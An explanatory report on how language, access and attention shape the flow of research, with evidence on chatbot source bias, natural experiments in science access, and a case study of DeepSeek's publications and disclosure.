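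Geologists hope to use machine translation to recover older work. In June 2026 Robakiewicz, Alvarez and colleagues, in *Lost in Non-Translation*, asked other researchers to tell them about important papers that English speakers had overlooked. They are mainly interested in work from before the 1970s, because an estimated 98.5% of geoscience papers from 2006 to 2015 were in English. One example is a 1967 Russian publication by Chumakov about a gorge buried beneath the Aswan High Dam in Egypt. Scientists elsewhere learned of it only by luck, through a deep-sea drilling expedition. Another is *diwa*, an idea about how stable parts of continents become active again, which the geologist Chen Guoda was developing in Chinese in the 1950s. English-speaking geologists know a version of it as the "metacraton".

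Robakiewicz and colleagues propose an open online database where people could post these papers with machine translations, discuss them and correct mistakes. They expect errors, and say that someone with scientific training has to check any translation before others rely on it, but they think circulating an imperfect version would do more good than harm. The article is a call for papers, so it can't yet show whether valuable papers like its two examples are rare or number in the hundreds.

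The project also depends on people who already know which papers to look for. Software can translate Chumakov's work in minutes, but a geologist who has never heard of the gorge has no reason to request it. Americans also neglect Chinese chemistry papers even when they are in English, and translation can't fix that.

In AI, translation would help most with interviews, theses and trade news. Much of this material loses value within months, so a database that relies on volunteers to nominate each item would be too slow. An AI agent that searches Chinese sources every day could both find and translate material. How useful this would be depends on which sources it chooses and how it describes them.

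### Bias in AI search tools

AI tools often rely on English sources even when better ones may exist in another language. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six models on news from six regions, four of which involved languages other than English. Nine of the models' ten main sources were primarily in English. In answers to Russian questions, 5.4% of citations went to English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* combined, and 2.2% went to the most prominent Russian-language outlet. An English report may omit details from the local original or give different figures, and someone who reads only the chatbot's summary won't notice.

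One reason may be that English material is easier to find online, but *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) shows that this can't be the only one. It gave models several documents and asked them to answer an English question, citing the right document. They cited it less accurately when it was in another language. This was true even when all the other documents were in that language too, so the models weren't just passing over the only foreign text. An AI research assistant with the same weakness could find a relevant Chinese paper and then cite a less relevant English one.

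The language of the question can also affect how many sources a user sees. *Sources of Truth* (2026) put the same mental health questions to several AI products in seven languages. ChatGPT gave an average of 17.5 sources in English and 4.3 in Twi, a language of Ghana, and it gave none in 23% of its Japanese answers. Perplexity, a search engine built on AI models, averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in every language, so ChatGPT's gaps don't seem to be an unavoidable result of asking in a less common language.

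In *Who Gets Recommended?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested language models' recommendations directly on AI research and found no evidence of bias towards rich countries. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and GLM, a Chinese model, for 50 important papers and 50 important scholars in each of four areas, including machine learning and natural language processing, and repeated each request three times. The models didn't recommend scholars from developed countries more than expected from lists that the researchers had compiled using citation counts and expert judgement.

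This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a list based on citations inherits any neglect of foreign work in those citations. A model that reproduced the list perfectly would look unbiased while repeating that neglect. Tian and colleagues also counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as an error, so a model got no credit for finding good work that others had missed. Only 20% of Claude's recommendations were correct, compared with 15% of ChatGPT's and 3% of GLM's. Today's tools can search the web and are far more accurate, so the test needs repeating.

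Models may also give more accurate information about some researchers than others. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) describes earlier work by the same team in which models listed a researcher's co-authors more accurately if the researcher had an Asian or White name. If that still holds, a student who uses a chatbot to find out who works with whom will probably get a more accurate picture of research in Beijing than in Nairobi.

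### Different answers in Chinese and English

Chatbots can also give different accounts of the same country depending on the language of the question. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, political questions about China in Chinese and in English. They put both answers into the same language, removed the labels and had nine research assistants choose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. The research assistants chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time, as expected by chance.

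Waight and colleagues think text from China's state-controlled media is the main cause. In the Chinese part of a public collection of training data, they found 3.1 million documents (1.64%) that closely matched articles the state had scripted or selected. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. The companies don't disclose what data they trained their models on, but the models completed distinctive phrases from state media at least as often as common phrases from the Chinese web.

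To test whether such text could change a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, extra training on scripted Chinese news. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect in the same direction. This shows that state media can cause the bias, but not how much of the difference in commercial models it explains. Chinese speakers might write more favourably about China even without state control.

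In a comparison of 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its main language, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English where the press was less free. This makes an explanation specific to China less likely. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* finds that a model's region of origin also influenced its judgements of political figures, and lists developers' choices of training data, supported languages and moderation rules as possible reasons.

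None of these questions concerned AI research. A chatbot will probably explain a training method in much the same way in either language, since state media have little reason to script coverage of that subject. Questions about whether China enforces its AI rules, or how independent its safety institute is, are more like the ones whose answers differed by language. An American and a Chinese official could each ask the same chatbot about China's AI policy in their own languages before a meeting and get different impressions, without knowing that language was part of the reason.

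The original tests date from 2023 and 2024. When Messing, a co-author of the paper, repeated the main ones on 2026 models, every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Asking in both languages is therefore a useful check, but it doesn't always work. DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favourable to China in both languages, and some of its English answers appeared to repeat phrases from Chinese state media.

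## Natural experiments: what happens when access is cut or opened

Reading in a second language takes scientists longer, but a survey can't show how much less research they do because of it. Economists wouldn't be allowed to test this by taking journals away from half of a country's scientists, but wars, blocked websites and political disputes have sometimes had a similar effect. Economists have compared the researchers who lost access with similar ones who kept it. None of the main studies is about AI alone, and two concern events from before the field existed.

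### How the comparison works

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a government blocks a website that economists use for research, while economists in a neighbouring country can still use it. The invented figures below show how many papers the average economist publishes in the five years before and after the block.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
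| Lost the website | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Kept the website | 8 | 10 | +2 |

The economists who lost the website went from 10 papers to 9, a loss of one in a simple before-and-after comparison. But their neighbours' output rose by two papers, so they would probably have gone from 10 to 12 if they had kept the website. The estimated effect of losing it is −1 − 2 = −3 papers, a quarter of what they would otherwise have published.

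This comparison works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the block. Researchers usually check whether the groups changed in parallel in earlier years. That makes the assumption more believable but can't prove it, because something else may have happened to one group at the same time as the block.

### Enemy science in the First World War

Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, calculated these delays from librarians' date stamps on each issue. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. Germany had sent 174 delegates to the main mathematics congress in 1908, but the organisers invited none in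 1920 or 1924.

Iaria and colleagues examined 35,126 papers from 1905 to 1930. They sorted each paper's references to research from the previous five years by whether the cited work came from the author's own country, another country on the same side, or the enemy side. After 1914, the enemy share fell by 22 percentage points relative to the home share.

They describe this as a decline of about 85%, because the enemy share was about 25% before the war. That exaggerates the fall. When an author replaces an enemy paper with one from home, the enemy share goes down and the home share goes up, so the change counts twice. The same calculation gives a fall of 131% for citations of the very best enemy research, which is impossible because a share can't fall by more than 100%. Since the three shares add up to 100%, the estimates imply that the enemy share itself still fell sharply, from about 25%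 to 13% on average, and to about 7% at its lowest, around the end of the war.

Most of the missing citations seem to have occurred because scientists lacked access to enemy research and didn't know about it, not because they refused to cite it. Iaria and colleagues found no decline in citations to enemy papers from before the war, which were already in scientists' libraries. If scientists had been refusing to cite the enemy, those citations should have fallen too. The results also changed little when they left out chemists, whose work on poison gas had caused particular bitterness. Language was not the obstacle, since the same scientists had read and cited the same journals before 1914.

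The loss of access also seems to have reduced research output. American biochemists had relied heavily on leading German research, while American biologists had relied more on American research. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the top 1% of foreign research lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%.

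The main reason for caution is that a world war disrupts science in many ways besides cutting access to research. Iaria and colleagues adjusted for changes that affected a whole field or a whole side, and found that scientists who relied on enemy research were no more likely to die than other scientists. But the war stopped journals and meetings together, so the study can't show how much harm came from losing each.

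### Google's departure from China

Google stopped running its censored Chinese search page in March 2010, and by the end of June people in mainland China could hardly use its search engine. Academic journals stayed online, but researchers lost a tool that many depended on to find papers. In a survey by the journal *Nature* shortly before, more than 80% of almost 800 Chinese researchers said they used Google to look for papers.

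In *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, Hussinger and Palladini (2024) compared economists in mainland China, who lost access to Google, with economists in Taiwan and Hong Kong, who kept it. They chose economics because its researchers need little equipment and publish almost entirely in journals. Relative to the other economists, the mainland economists' output fell by about 28% and citations of their work fell by about 30%. Output fell by 39.5% among the quarter of mainland economists who had been most cited per paper.

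Economists with foreign co-authors lost only 20% of their output. Hussinger and Palladini think these economists could hear about new work from their co-authors. This fits the evidence from chemistry that people often learn of papers through personal contacts. But these economists may also have had other advantages, such as a login at a foreign university.

A 28% fall is surprisingly large for the loss of a search engine, because mainland economists could still go directly to journal websites or use Baidu, Google's main Chinese competitor. If mainland universities changed how they hired or promoted economists around 2010, that change could explain the fall instead. The study measures what economists published, not what they knew about, so it gives only indirect evidence of blind spots.

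In *Shadow of the Great Firewall* (2020), Zheng and Wang studied what happened after China blocked all of Google's remaining services in June 2014. They compared inventors in China with inventors of similar things in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, using patents that both groups had filed in the United States. After the block, the inventors in China drew on knowledge closer to what they already knew, and their inventions became less valuable. Zheng and Wang argue that a good search engine helps people understand unfamiliar subjects as well as saving them time.

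Only inventors with business abroad file American patents, so the result may not apply to other inventors. Many people in China had already stopped using Google by 2014, so part of the loss came before the block and the study probably understates the total effect.

In both studies, the papers were available, but researchers had become less likely to come across them. Language played a part too, because Baidu ranked Chinese results above foreign ones. Someone who switched from Google would have seen fewer English pages even if their English was perfect.

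### Tensions between the United States and China

Chinese scientists could still open American journals as political tensions grew from 2016 onwards, but they cited American work less, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found in *Building a Wall Around Science*. The study covers 2.1 million papers in science, engineering and medicine that teams in China published from 2011 to 2019.

For each paper, Flynn and colleagues compared the share of references to American work with the share to British work. As Chinese science improved, Chinese researchers needed foreign research less, which should have lowered both shares. If the American share fell relative to the British one, the tensions were a more likely cause. The last two percentages in the table were calculated for this report from the averages in the study.

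| References in Chinese papers to | Fall in American share relative to British share | Fall as a percentage of the average American share |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 1.4 points | 6.5% |
| Papers from the last five years | 1.4 points | 10% |
| The most cited 1% of papers | 1.4 points | about 4% |
| The most cited 1% from the last five years | 3.2 points | about 12% |

Citations fell most for recent frontier work, but a paper's age mattered more than its fame. Chinese authors still cited famous older American papers almost as much as before. Flynn and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that less knowledge was reaching China. If authors had only wanted to avoid American names, they should have dropped old and new papers equally.

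The British comparison has a weakness, because the two countries started from different levels. American papers made up about 21% of references in these Chinese papers, and British ones about 4%. If Chinese authors had cut their citations of both countries by 8%, the American share would have fallen by 1.7 points and the British share by 0.3. The difference is 1.4 points, the same as the study's main estimate, without any turn away from the United States in particular. Flynn and colleagues counter that the gap between the two shares was stable before 2016 and then narrowed abruptly, whereas Chinese science had been improving for years. The tensions are therefore a plausible cause, but the size of their effect is uncertain.

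To test whether American researchers also cited Chinese work less, Flynn and colleagues compared papers by American teams with papers by British ones. Chinese work made up only 1.7% of the references in these papers, so the American teams had few such citations to lose. The share of American references that went to Chinese work didn't change significantly relative to the British share, but the estimate is consistent with anything from a fall of about 9% to a rise of about 7%. American citation of Chinese work could therefore have dropped as much as Chinese citation of American work did, so the result suggests, without establishing, that the tensions reduced the flow of knowledge to China but not from it.

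Citing less American work didn't noticeably harm Chinese research, at least by 2019. Scientists in China who had relied on American papers published about as much afterwards as those who had relied on British ones. The clearest losses were in the United States, where researchers with Chinese names saw their output fall by 8% to 11% compared with similar colleagues and were 10% more likely to stop publishing.

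### The chilling effect

Flynn and colleagues attribute much of this to a chilling effect, in which people avoid something they are allowed to do because they fear the consequences. Students with Chinese names became 15% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States after 2016, and many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The researchers estimate that American universities lost about 5,760 Chinese doctoral students by 2019. If personal contacts help papers get noticed, fewer American researchers will hear about these students' later work.

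Fear seems to have mattered more than formal rules. The changes began in 2016, before new visa limits for some science students and two years before the Justice Department's China Initiative, which investigated suspected theft of research. The US refusal rate for Chinese student visa applicants didn't jump in 2016 compared with the rate for other foreigners. Students with Chinese names who had never studied in China also became less likely to choose American universities. Among researchers already in the United States, output fell even for those with Chinese surnames and Western first names, many of whom were probably born in the country.

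Enrolment of students with Chinese names fell at universities in Republican-leaning states but not in Democratic-leaning ones. Applications from China followed the same pattern, although only two universities supplied usable figures. In a survey by Xie and colleagues, which Flynn and colleagues cite, 72% of American scientists of Chinese descent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers.

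The fear may also have changed what researchers cited. American teams that included a member with a Chinese name became less likely to cite work from China, although American teams on average did not. These researchers seemed the most willing to cite Chinese papers in chemistry, so their caution could do more harm than the small change in the average suggests. They may have known the papers and left them out, which would not have affected their own knowledge, but their readers would still have lost a way of finding the papers.

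An effect that starts in 2016 is hard to attribute to the rules of 2018, but it is also rather early to attribute to the tensions. Most students who started a doctorate in autumn 2016 had applied the previous winter, and many papers published that year were finished before it began. Donald Trump was campaigning against China by then but had not been elected.

*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, a study of American medical research by Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2022), avoids this problem by using a precise date. In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asked universities to look for scientists who had hidden foreign funding. The study compares 35,140 scientists who had a co-author at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. It counts 2019 as the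 first year in which an effect could appear, because papers take time to publish.

The scientists with Chinese co-authors then published 2.1% fewer medical and life science papers than the comparison group, and those papers received 10.1% fewer citations. By July 2021 the NIH had disclosed investigations of only 214 scientists, about 90% of which involved China. The effect was no larger at universities with publicly known cases than at others, which suggests that scientists changed their behaviour even when they weren't investigated.

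Jia and colleagues found that the decline began in 2019, before China's Covid-19 border closures made joint work harder in 2020, so the pandemic cannot explain its start. The loss of citations is harder to interpret because Chinese authors cite a lot of Chinese research. An American who stops publishing with colleagues in Shanghai may therefore lose Chinese readers even if the research is as good as before.

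Jia and colleagues also interviewed 12 scientists, several of whom said they were less willing to start new projects with colleagues in China. *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that some felt they had to choose between American research money and their Chinese partners. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this was, but they explain how an investigation of a few hundred people could affect thousands.

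### Cheaper books and more translations

During the Second World War, the American government seized German copyrights and let American publishers reprint German science books. In *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, Biasi and Moser (2018) studied 334 of these books on chemistry and mathematics. On average, the reprints cost 25% less than the originals. One handbook of laboratory methods fell from $128 to $84.50, which was still a lot of money in the 1940s.

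Biasi and Moser checked whether authors writing in English, who benefited most from the American reprints, began to cite the German books more than authors writing in other languages did. English-language citations might have risen anyway as American science grew fast, so they also compared the German books with similar Swiss ones, which American publishers couldn't reprint because Switzerland was neutral. Combining the two comparisons, they estimate that the programme increased English-language citations of the German books by 67%.

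The reprints were exact copies in German, which most scientists could still read, so the programme is a good test of the effect of price with language held constant. By 1956, both rich and poor libraries had the reprinted books, while the Swiss ones remained concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Citations rose most near libraries that had bought the reprints. In the final version of the study, published in 2021, Biasi and Moser also conclude that lower costs especially helped scientists at less wealthy institutions.

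Price may not explain all of the increase. The programme also put more copies into circulation, and a library that had never seen the German edition for sale might have bought the new American one. The benefits also took a long time to appear. Library cards show that scientists first borrowed the reprints around 1946 and first loans peaked around 1955.

The gains were larger in mathematics than in chemistry. Easier access to knowledge helps most when knowledge is the main thing researchers lack. A mathematician with a new book can start work with pen and paper, but a chemist may still lack the necessary laboratory.

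There is less evidence about language. In *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (2014), Abramitzky and Sin studied how the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe affected translations. According to Iaria and colleagues' summary, publishers rarely translated books from Western languages into those of communist countries before the collapse, but did so much more often afterwards. The shortage of translations during the Cold War therefore had more to do with politics than with a lack of translators.

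Of these events, only the end of communism directly changed how much foreign work people could read in their own language. But counting translations doesn't show whether scientists read them or did better research as a result. The end of communism also brought new publishers, freer travel and access to the originals, so even a rise in research quality would have been hard to attribute to translation.

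When English editions of the books appeared, American researchers began citing those instead of the German reprints. This suggests that scientists who could manage with German preferred English when they had the choice. Translation may also have brought the books new readers, but the change in citations doesn't show that it did.

### Why falling citations and shrinking home bias can both be true

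The finding that Chinese scientists cite less American work seems to conflict with Deng and colleagues' finding that China's home bias is shrinking. If Chinese authors are becoming more open to foreign research, we might expect them to cite American work more.

Deng and colleagues asked whether Chinese authors cite Chinese work more than the size of Chinese science would predict, while Flynn and colleagues asked whether Chinese authors cite American work less than they used to, with British work as the comparison. The answer to both questions can be yes, as an invented example shows.

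| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| China's expected share of references | 10% | 24% |
| China's actual share of Chinese authors' references | 20% | 36% |
| Ratio of actual to expected share | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| American share | 30% | 20% |
| British share | 4% | 4% |

Chinese authors in this example cite more Chinese work, but the increase is smaller than expected from the growth of Chinese science, so their measured home bias falls. The American share of their citations falls by 10 points, while the British share stays the same. Authors could also replace American papers with German or Korean ones, which would lower the American share without affecting home bias.

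The two studies also cover different periods. Deng and colleagues followed a gradual trend up to 2025, while Flynn and colleagues looked for a sudden change in 2016 and stopped in 2019. A brief or moderate turn away from American papers could easily go unnoticed in a longer trend that includes every foreign country.

The two findings are therefore compatible, but neither is much evidence of whether Chinese scientists are becoming more open. Growth alone can lower the ratio, and an equal cut in all foreign citations can produce the result of the British comparison. A better test would track each foreign country's share of citations separately, relative to how much that country published, and continue past 2019.

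### How far the results apply to AI

New AI papers are usually free preprints, which has mostly removed barriers like the 500-day wait for a foreign journal in 1917 and the $84.50 price of a book in 1942. Removing what remains of these barriers would probably achieve much less than the historical estimates suggest.

Like the cheap reprints, open weights let a university with little money study a model it could otherwise only rent or read about. But researchers still need chips to run a large model, and far more to train one. This need for equipment makes AI closer to chemistry than to mathematics, so the weights alone will help a poorly equipped laboratory less than a rich one.

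The Google studies are more relevant to AI today than the historical ones, because they concern papers that were online but hard to find. Iaria and colleagues similarly argue that the hardest part of access today is picking out the best work from millions of papers. Many researchers now use AI assistants for that. If a country lost access to the best assistants, its researchers might begin to search closer to home, as Chinese inventors did after 2014. China would probably lose less now, because its own models are much closer to the best American ones than Baidu was to Google for finding foreign research.

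Fear probably affects AI researchers much as it affects other scientists. Free preprints don't remove the worries of a student who is afraid to move to Texas, or a professor who thinks a Chinese co-author could endanger a grant. Flynn and colleagues included computing among their 11 fields but don't give separate results for it. Fang and colleagues found that the two countries were not separating in AI patents, which is a reason to doubt that citations fell as much in AI. However, the companies that file most American AI patents may worry less about these risks than university researchers do.

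None of these events forced anyone to publish a secret, so they can't show what Chinese or European researchers would gain if OpenAI or Anthropic disclosed how it trains its models. Evidence from the First World War suggests that the gain could be large, since the scientists hurt most by losing access to foreign work were those who had relied on the very best of it. But those scientists had already built their research on that work, and researchers who are new to a piece of knowledge may need years to make use of it.

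The studies are even weaker evidence of what English speakers would gain from Chinese-language material. Nearly all of them concern researchers who lost or gained access to work they already knew was valuable. Most English-speaking AI researchers have never relied on Chinese interviews, theses or trade news, so losing access, as they partly have since China limited foreign access to some databases, would cause little visible change in their work. The material could still be valuable, because they might have been missing just as much before they lost access.

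## Case study: DeepSeek and the limits of open publication

The work of DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou owned by a hedge fund, is a well-documented example of research that was free, in English and widely overlooked. On 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, fell by about 17%. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss by any company in American stock market history. According to CTV News, investors around the world dumped technology stocks because they worried that DeepSeek's cheaper models could threaten the industry's leaders.

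The figure of $5.6 million alarmed many of them because it appeared to be the whole cost of a model about as good as the leading American ones. DeepSeek had published the figure a month earlier, in the introduction to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

### What DeepSeek published, and when

By then DeepSeek had been publishing its methods in English for a year. In the table, a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

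| Date | Publication | Method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | DeepSeekMoE paper | DeepSeek's version of "mixture of experts" | No total |
| February 2024 | DeepSeekMath paper | The algorithm that later trained R1 | No total |
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 report | Mixture of experts plus a way to save memory | 172,800 GPU hours per trillion tokens |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 report | Much the same design, nearly three times as large | 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.576 million |
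| January 2025 | R1 preprint | Learning to reason by trial and error | None |
| September 2025 | R1 paper in *Nature* | The same, in more detail | 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000, on top of V3 |

A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, which saves a great deal of computing. Google had used the idea in 2020, and the French company Mistral used it in January 2024, the same month DeepSeek described its own version. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) therefore concludes that V3's design was not unexpected, but admits that this is easier to see with hindsight.

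The low cost wasn't new either. DeepSeek trained V2 on 8.1 trillion tokens, which took about 1.4 million GPU hours, based on the figures in the V2 report. At $2 an hour, the rental price DeepSeek later assumed for V3, that comes to $2.8 million. Anyone who did this calculation in May 2024, eight months before the market fell, would have known that a Chinese company could train a large model for a few million dollars.

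The V3 report mentioned that DeepSeek had used answers from "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models" in the last stage of V3's training, so attentive readers knew in December that a reasoning model of that name existed. The company had also put a preview of the model online in November.

R1 itself was a bigger advance. OpenAI had released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in September 2024 without explaining how it was trained. DeepSeek explained how it had trained a similar model. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe giving V3's base model questions with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program scores each one, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

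advantage = (the answer's score − the group's average score) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones and less likely to write ones like the wrong ones. Nobody has to show the model how to reason. According to the revised version of the paper, the average score of R1-Zero, a model trained only in this way, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on a difficult American mathematics competition.

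### Who had noticed

Some people outside China were paying attention to DeepSeek well before January. In July 2024 the Chinese business outlet Waves (暗涌) published a long interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Its introduction listed Americans who admired the V2 report, including the lead analyst of SemiAnalysis and a former OpenAI employee who had tried the training settings on his own models. ChinaTalk, an American newsletter, published an English translation in November. In the interview, Liang said his problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

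Specialists responded quickly to the V3 report. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI with a huge online following, called the budget "a joke" in a post on the day of the release. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) says that an earlier edition predicted an open model would surpass o1, and that R1 then did. Benaich is an investor judging his own forecast, and Guo and colleagues' results are mixed. R1 beat o1 on one programming test by 65.9% to 63.4%, but lost on graduate-level science questions by 71.5% to 75.7%. Still, Benaich was right that o1's lead would be short.

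Chinese readers had more reason to know the company. V2 was so cheap to use that it set off a price war among China's large technology companies in May 2024, which the Chinese business press covered heavily. An American investor who read only English could have learned about DeepSeek from a few newsletters and one long translation, but would have had to look for them.

### Did the market lack the news or misread it?

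Specialists began discussing the $5.6 million figure in December, but investors did not react until a month later. One explanation is that the news took that long to travel from researchers to fund managers. R1 and DeepSeek's free chatbot, which reached the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend, may have given people who would never open a technical report a reason to pay attention.

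Another view is that investors saw the news but misread it. They compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, research and staff. The V3 report says directly below the calculation that the figure covers only the official training of V3, not earlier research and test runs.

The spending left out of the published figure could be large. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips in less than two months. At the same assumed rate of $2 per chip-hour, a full year on that cluster would cost $36 million, so DeepSeek could have spent several times the published figure on experiments using that cluster alone. SemiAnalysis estimated days after the crash that the company's servers had cost about $1.6 billion in all. DeepSeek has never published a total that would confirm or refute this.

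In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), an essay published that week, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that people had misread DeepSeek's costs. He wrote that training costs had been falling quickly for years and that V3 was roughly where the trend predicted. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable model, for a few tens of millions of dollars, so he thought DeepSeek's saving was real but much smaller than the headlines suggested. Amodei was defending a competing product and the chip controls that DeepSeek seemed to have overcome, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives, because DeepSeek's own report lists what its cost figure excludes.

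Investors may also have drawn the wrong conclusion about Nvidia. Cheaper training can increase demand for chips, because more companies can afford to train models and the richest can train better models for the same money. Nvidia's market value passed $4 trillion in July 2025, well above its level before the crash. Much else happened between the crash and July, so the recovery doesn't prove that investors were wrong to sell.

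The same misreading occurred in September, when the *Nature* paper put the cost of R1 at $294,000. That figure covers only the step from V3's base model to R1, but heise online's *Deepseek-R1*, a German news report, had the headline "AI training costs less than $300,000", and CTV News compared the sum with much higher American figures. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* did add that DeepSeek had first spent about $6 million on the base model.

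This repetition favours the misreading explanation, since DeepSeek was well known by September. But the two explanations could both be true. Someone who had followed DeepSeek since V2 would have been less shocked by the figure in January and more likely to know what it left out.

### Sorting the misses by cause

| What outsiders missed | Where it was in January 2025 | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's efficient design | English papers from 2024 | Attention |
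| V3's cost and what it excluded | English report from December 2024 | Attention |
| The founder's aims and his view of the chip ban | Chinese interview, translated after four months | Language, then attention |
| The cost and hardware of R1's training | Unpublished until September 2025 | Secrecy |
| Total spending, all chips owned, the training data | Never published | Secrecy |

Language mattered less than the episode's reputation suggests. Nearly all the technical material was in English from the start, and the most important Chinese text had been translated into English two months before the crash. Better translation would have helped a few specialists in the summer of 2024, but it would have done little for fund managers who hadn't looked at a table already available in English.

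Limited access hindered DeepSeek but was almost no obstacle for foreign researchers. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek had to take o1's test results from OpenAI's reports because the model was difficult to use from mainland China, while Americans could download R1 and test it themselves.

### What weights, reports and papers let outsiders check

| Form of publication | What outsiders can check | What it usually leaves out |
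|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Abilities, size, behaviour, cost of running the model | Data, training code, failed runs, cost of training |
| Technical report | Whether the method works when others try it, and whether the numbers fit together | Whatever the company prefers to keep |
| Peer-reviewed paper | The same, plus answers to reviewers' questions | Most of the data, total computing, internal models |

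Open weights are the best evidence of what a model can do, because anyone with enough chips can test the model on questions its developer never saw. But researchers can learn little from the weights about how the developer made the model. One company could spend $5 million and another $500 million on models of the same size and ability, and the files they released would look much alike.

A technical report can fill part of that gap, and readers can sometimes test its claims with arithmetic. A common rule of thumb for the number of calculations in a training run is

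6 × active parameters × tokens

Training V3 took about 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU hours for the main run, so each chip would have needed to average about 340 trillion calculations a second. That is roughly a third of the H800's rated speed at ordinary precision, which a well-run cluster can achieve, and DeepSeek did much of the work at a lower, faster precision. The published hours are therefore plausible. Outsiders can confirm the parameter count from the weights, but they have to rely on DeepSeek's report for the number of tokens.

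Readers can also test a method by using it. Within days of R1's release, a group at Berkeley led by Jiayi Pan used the same kind of training to teach a very small model a number game, for about $30. This showed that the basic idea works, but it didn't show that DeepSeek had made R1 exactly as described.

Developers rarely publish their failures, although reports of them could save others the most money. The January preprint on R1 was better than most because it described two approaches that DeepSeek had tried and abandoned, but it didn't include their cost.

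Peer review led DeepSeek to disclose more. According to heise online, the January preprint had no figures on cost or hardware, and DeepSeek supplied them during the review. The revised paper lists 512 H800 chips for the main training and A100 chips for trials on a smaller model. The United States had barred the sale of A100s to China in 2022, but DeepSeek may well have bought them before the ban. The revision also describes the training questions by subject, including 26,000 in mathematics and 15,000 logic puzzles, and has a section on safety.

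Reviewers can ask a company what a training run cost and judge whether the answer is plausible, but they can't audit its accounts. The reviewed version also appeared eight months after the preprint, and a model can become obsolete in less time than that.

A dispute about R1's origins shows why the training data matter. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek denied in documents published with the paper that R1's success had depended on rivals' output. Guo and colleagues write that the base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. They say they didn't deliberately add any. Both accounts could be honest, and outsiders can't resolve the dispute without seeing the data.

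Full disclosure is rare but possible. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code. The consortium used public supercomputers, so it had less reason than a company to protect what it had learned.

### American and Chinese developers compared

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of a yearly study, is the most thorough comparison of what developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main model, such as whether the company discloses how much data it used or who tested the model for risks. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while the only two Chinese companies in the study, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored 32 and 26.

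American companies appear more open on average than Chinese ones, but the size of the gap depends on which companies are counted. Without IBM, the American average is 36.5 and the Chinese average is 29. Also excluding Writer, a smaller American company that sells to businesses, lowers the American average to about 31. Neither IBM nor Writer makes the models people usually mean when they talk about a race with China.

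The companies also differ greatly in what they disclose, which the totals don't show. This table gives the percentage of points that five leading developers earned on some of the main topics.

| Topic | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | 44 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Size and make-up of the data | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
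| Where the data came from | 17 | 17 | 25 | 33 | 8 |
| Risks | 20 | 0 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Safeguards in the model | 20 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Monitoring after release | 0 | 0 | 57 | 43 | 71 |

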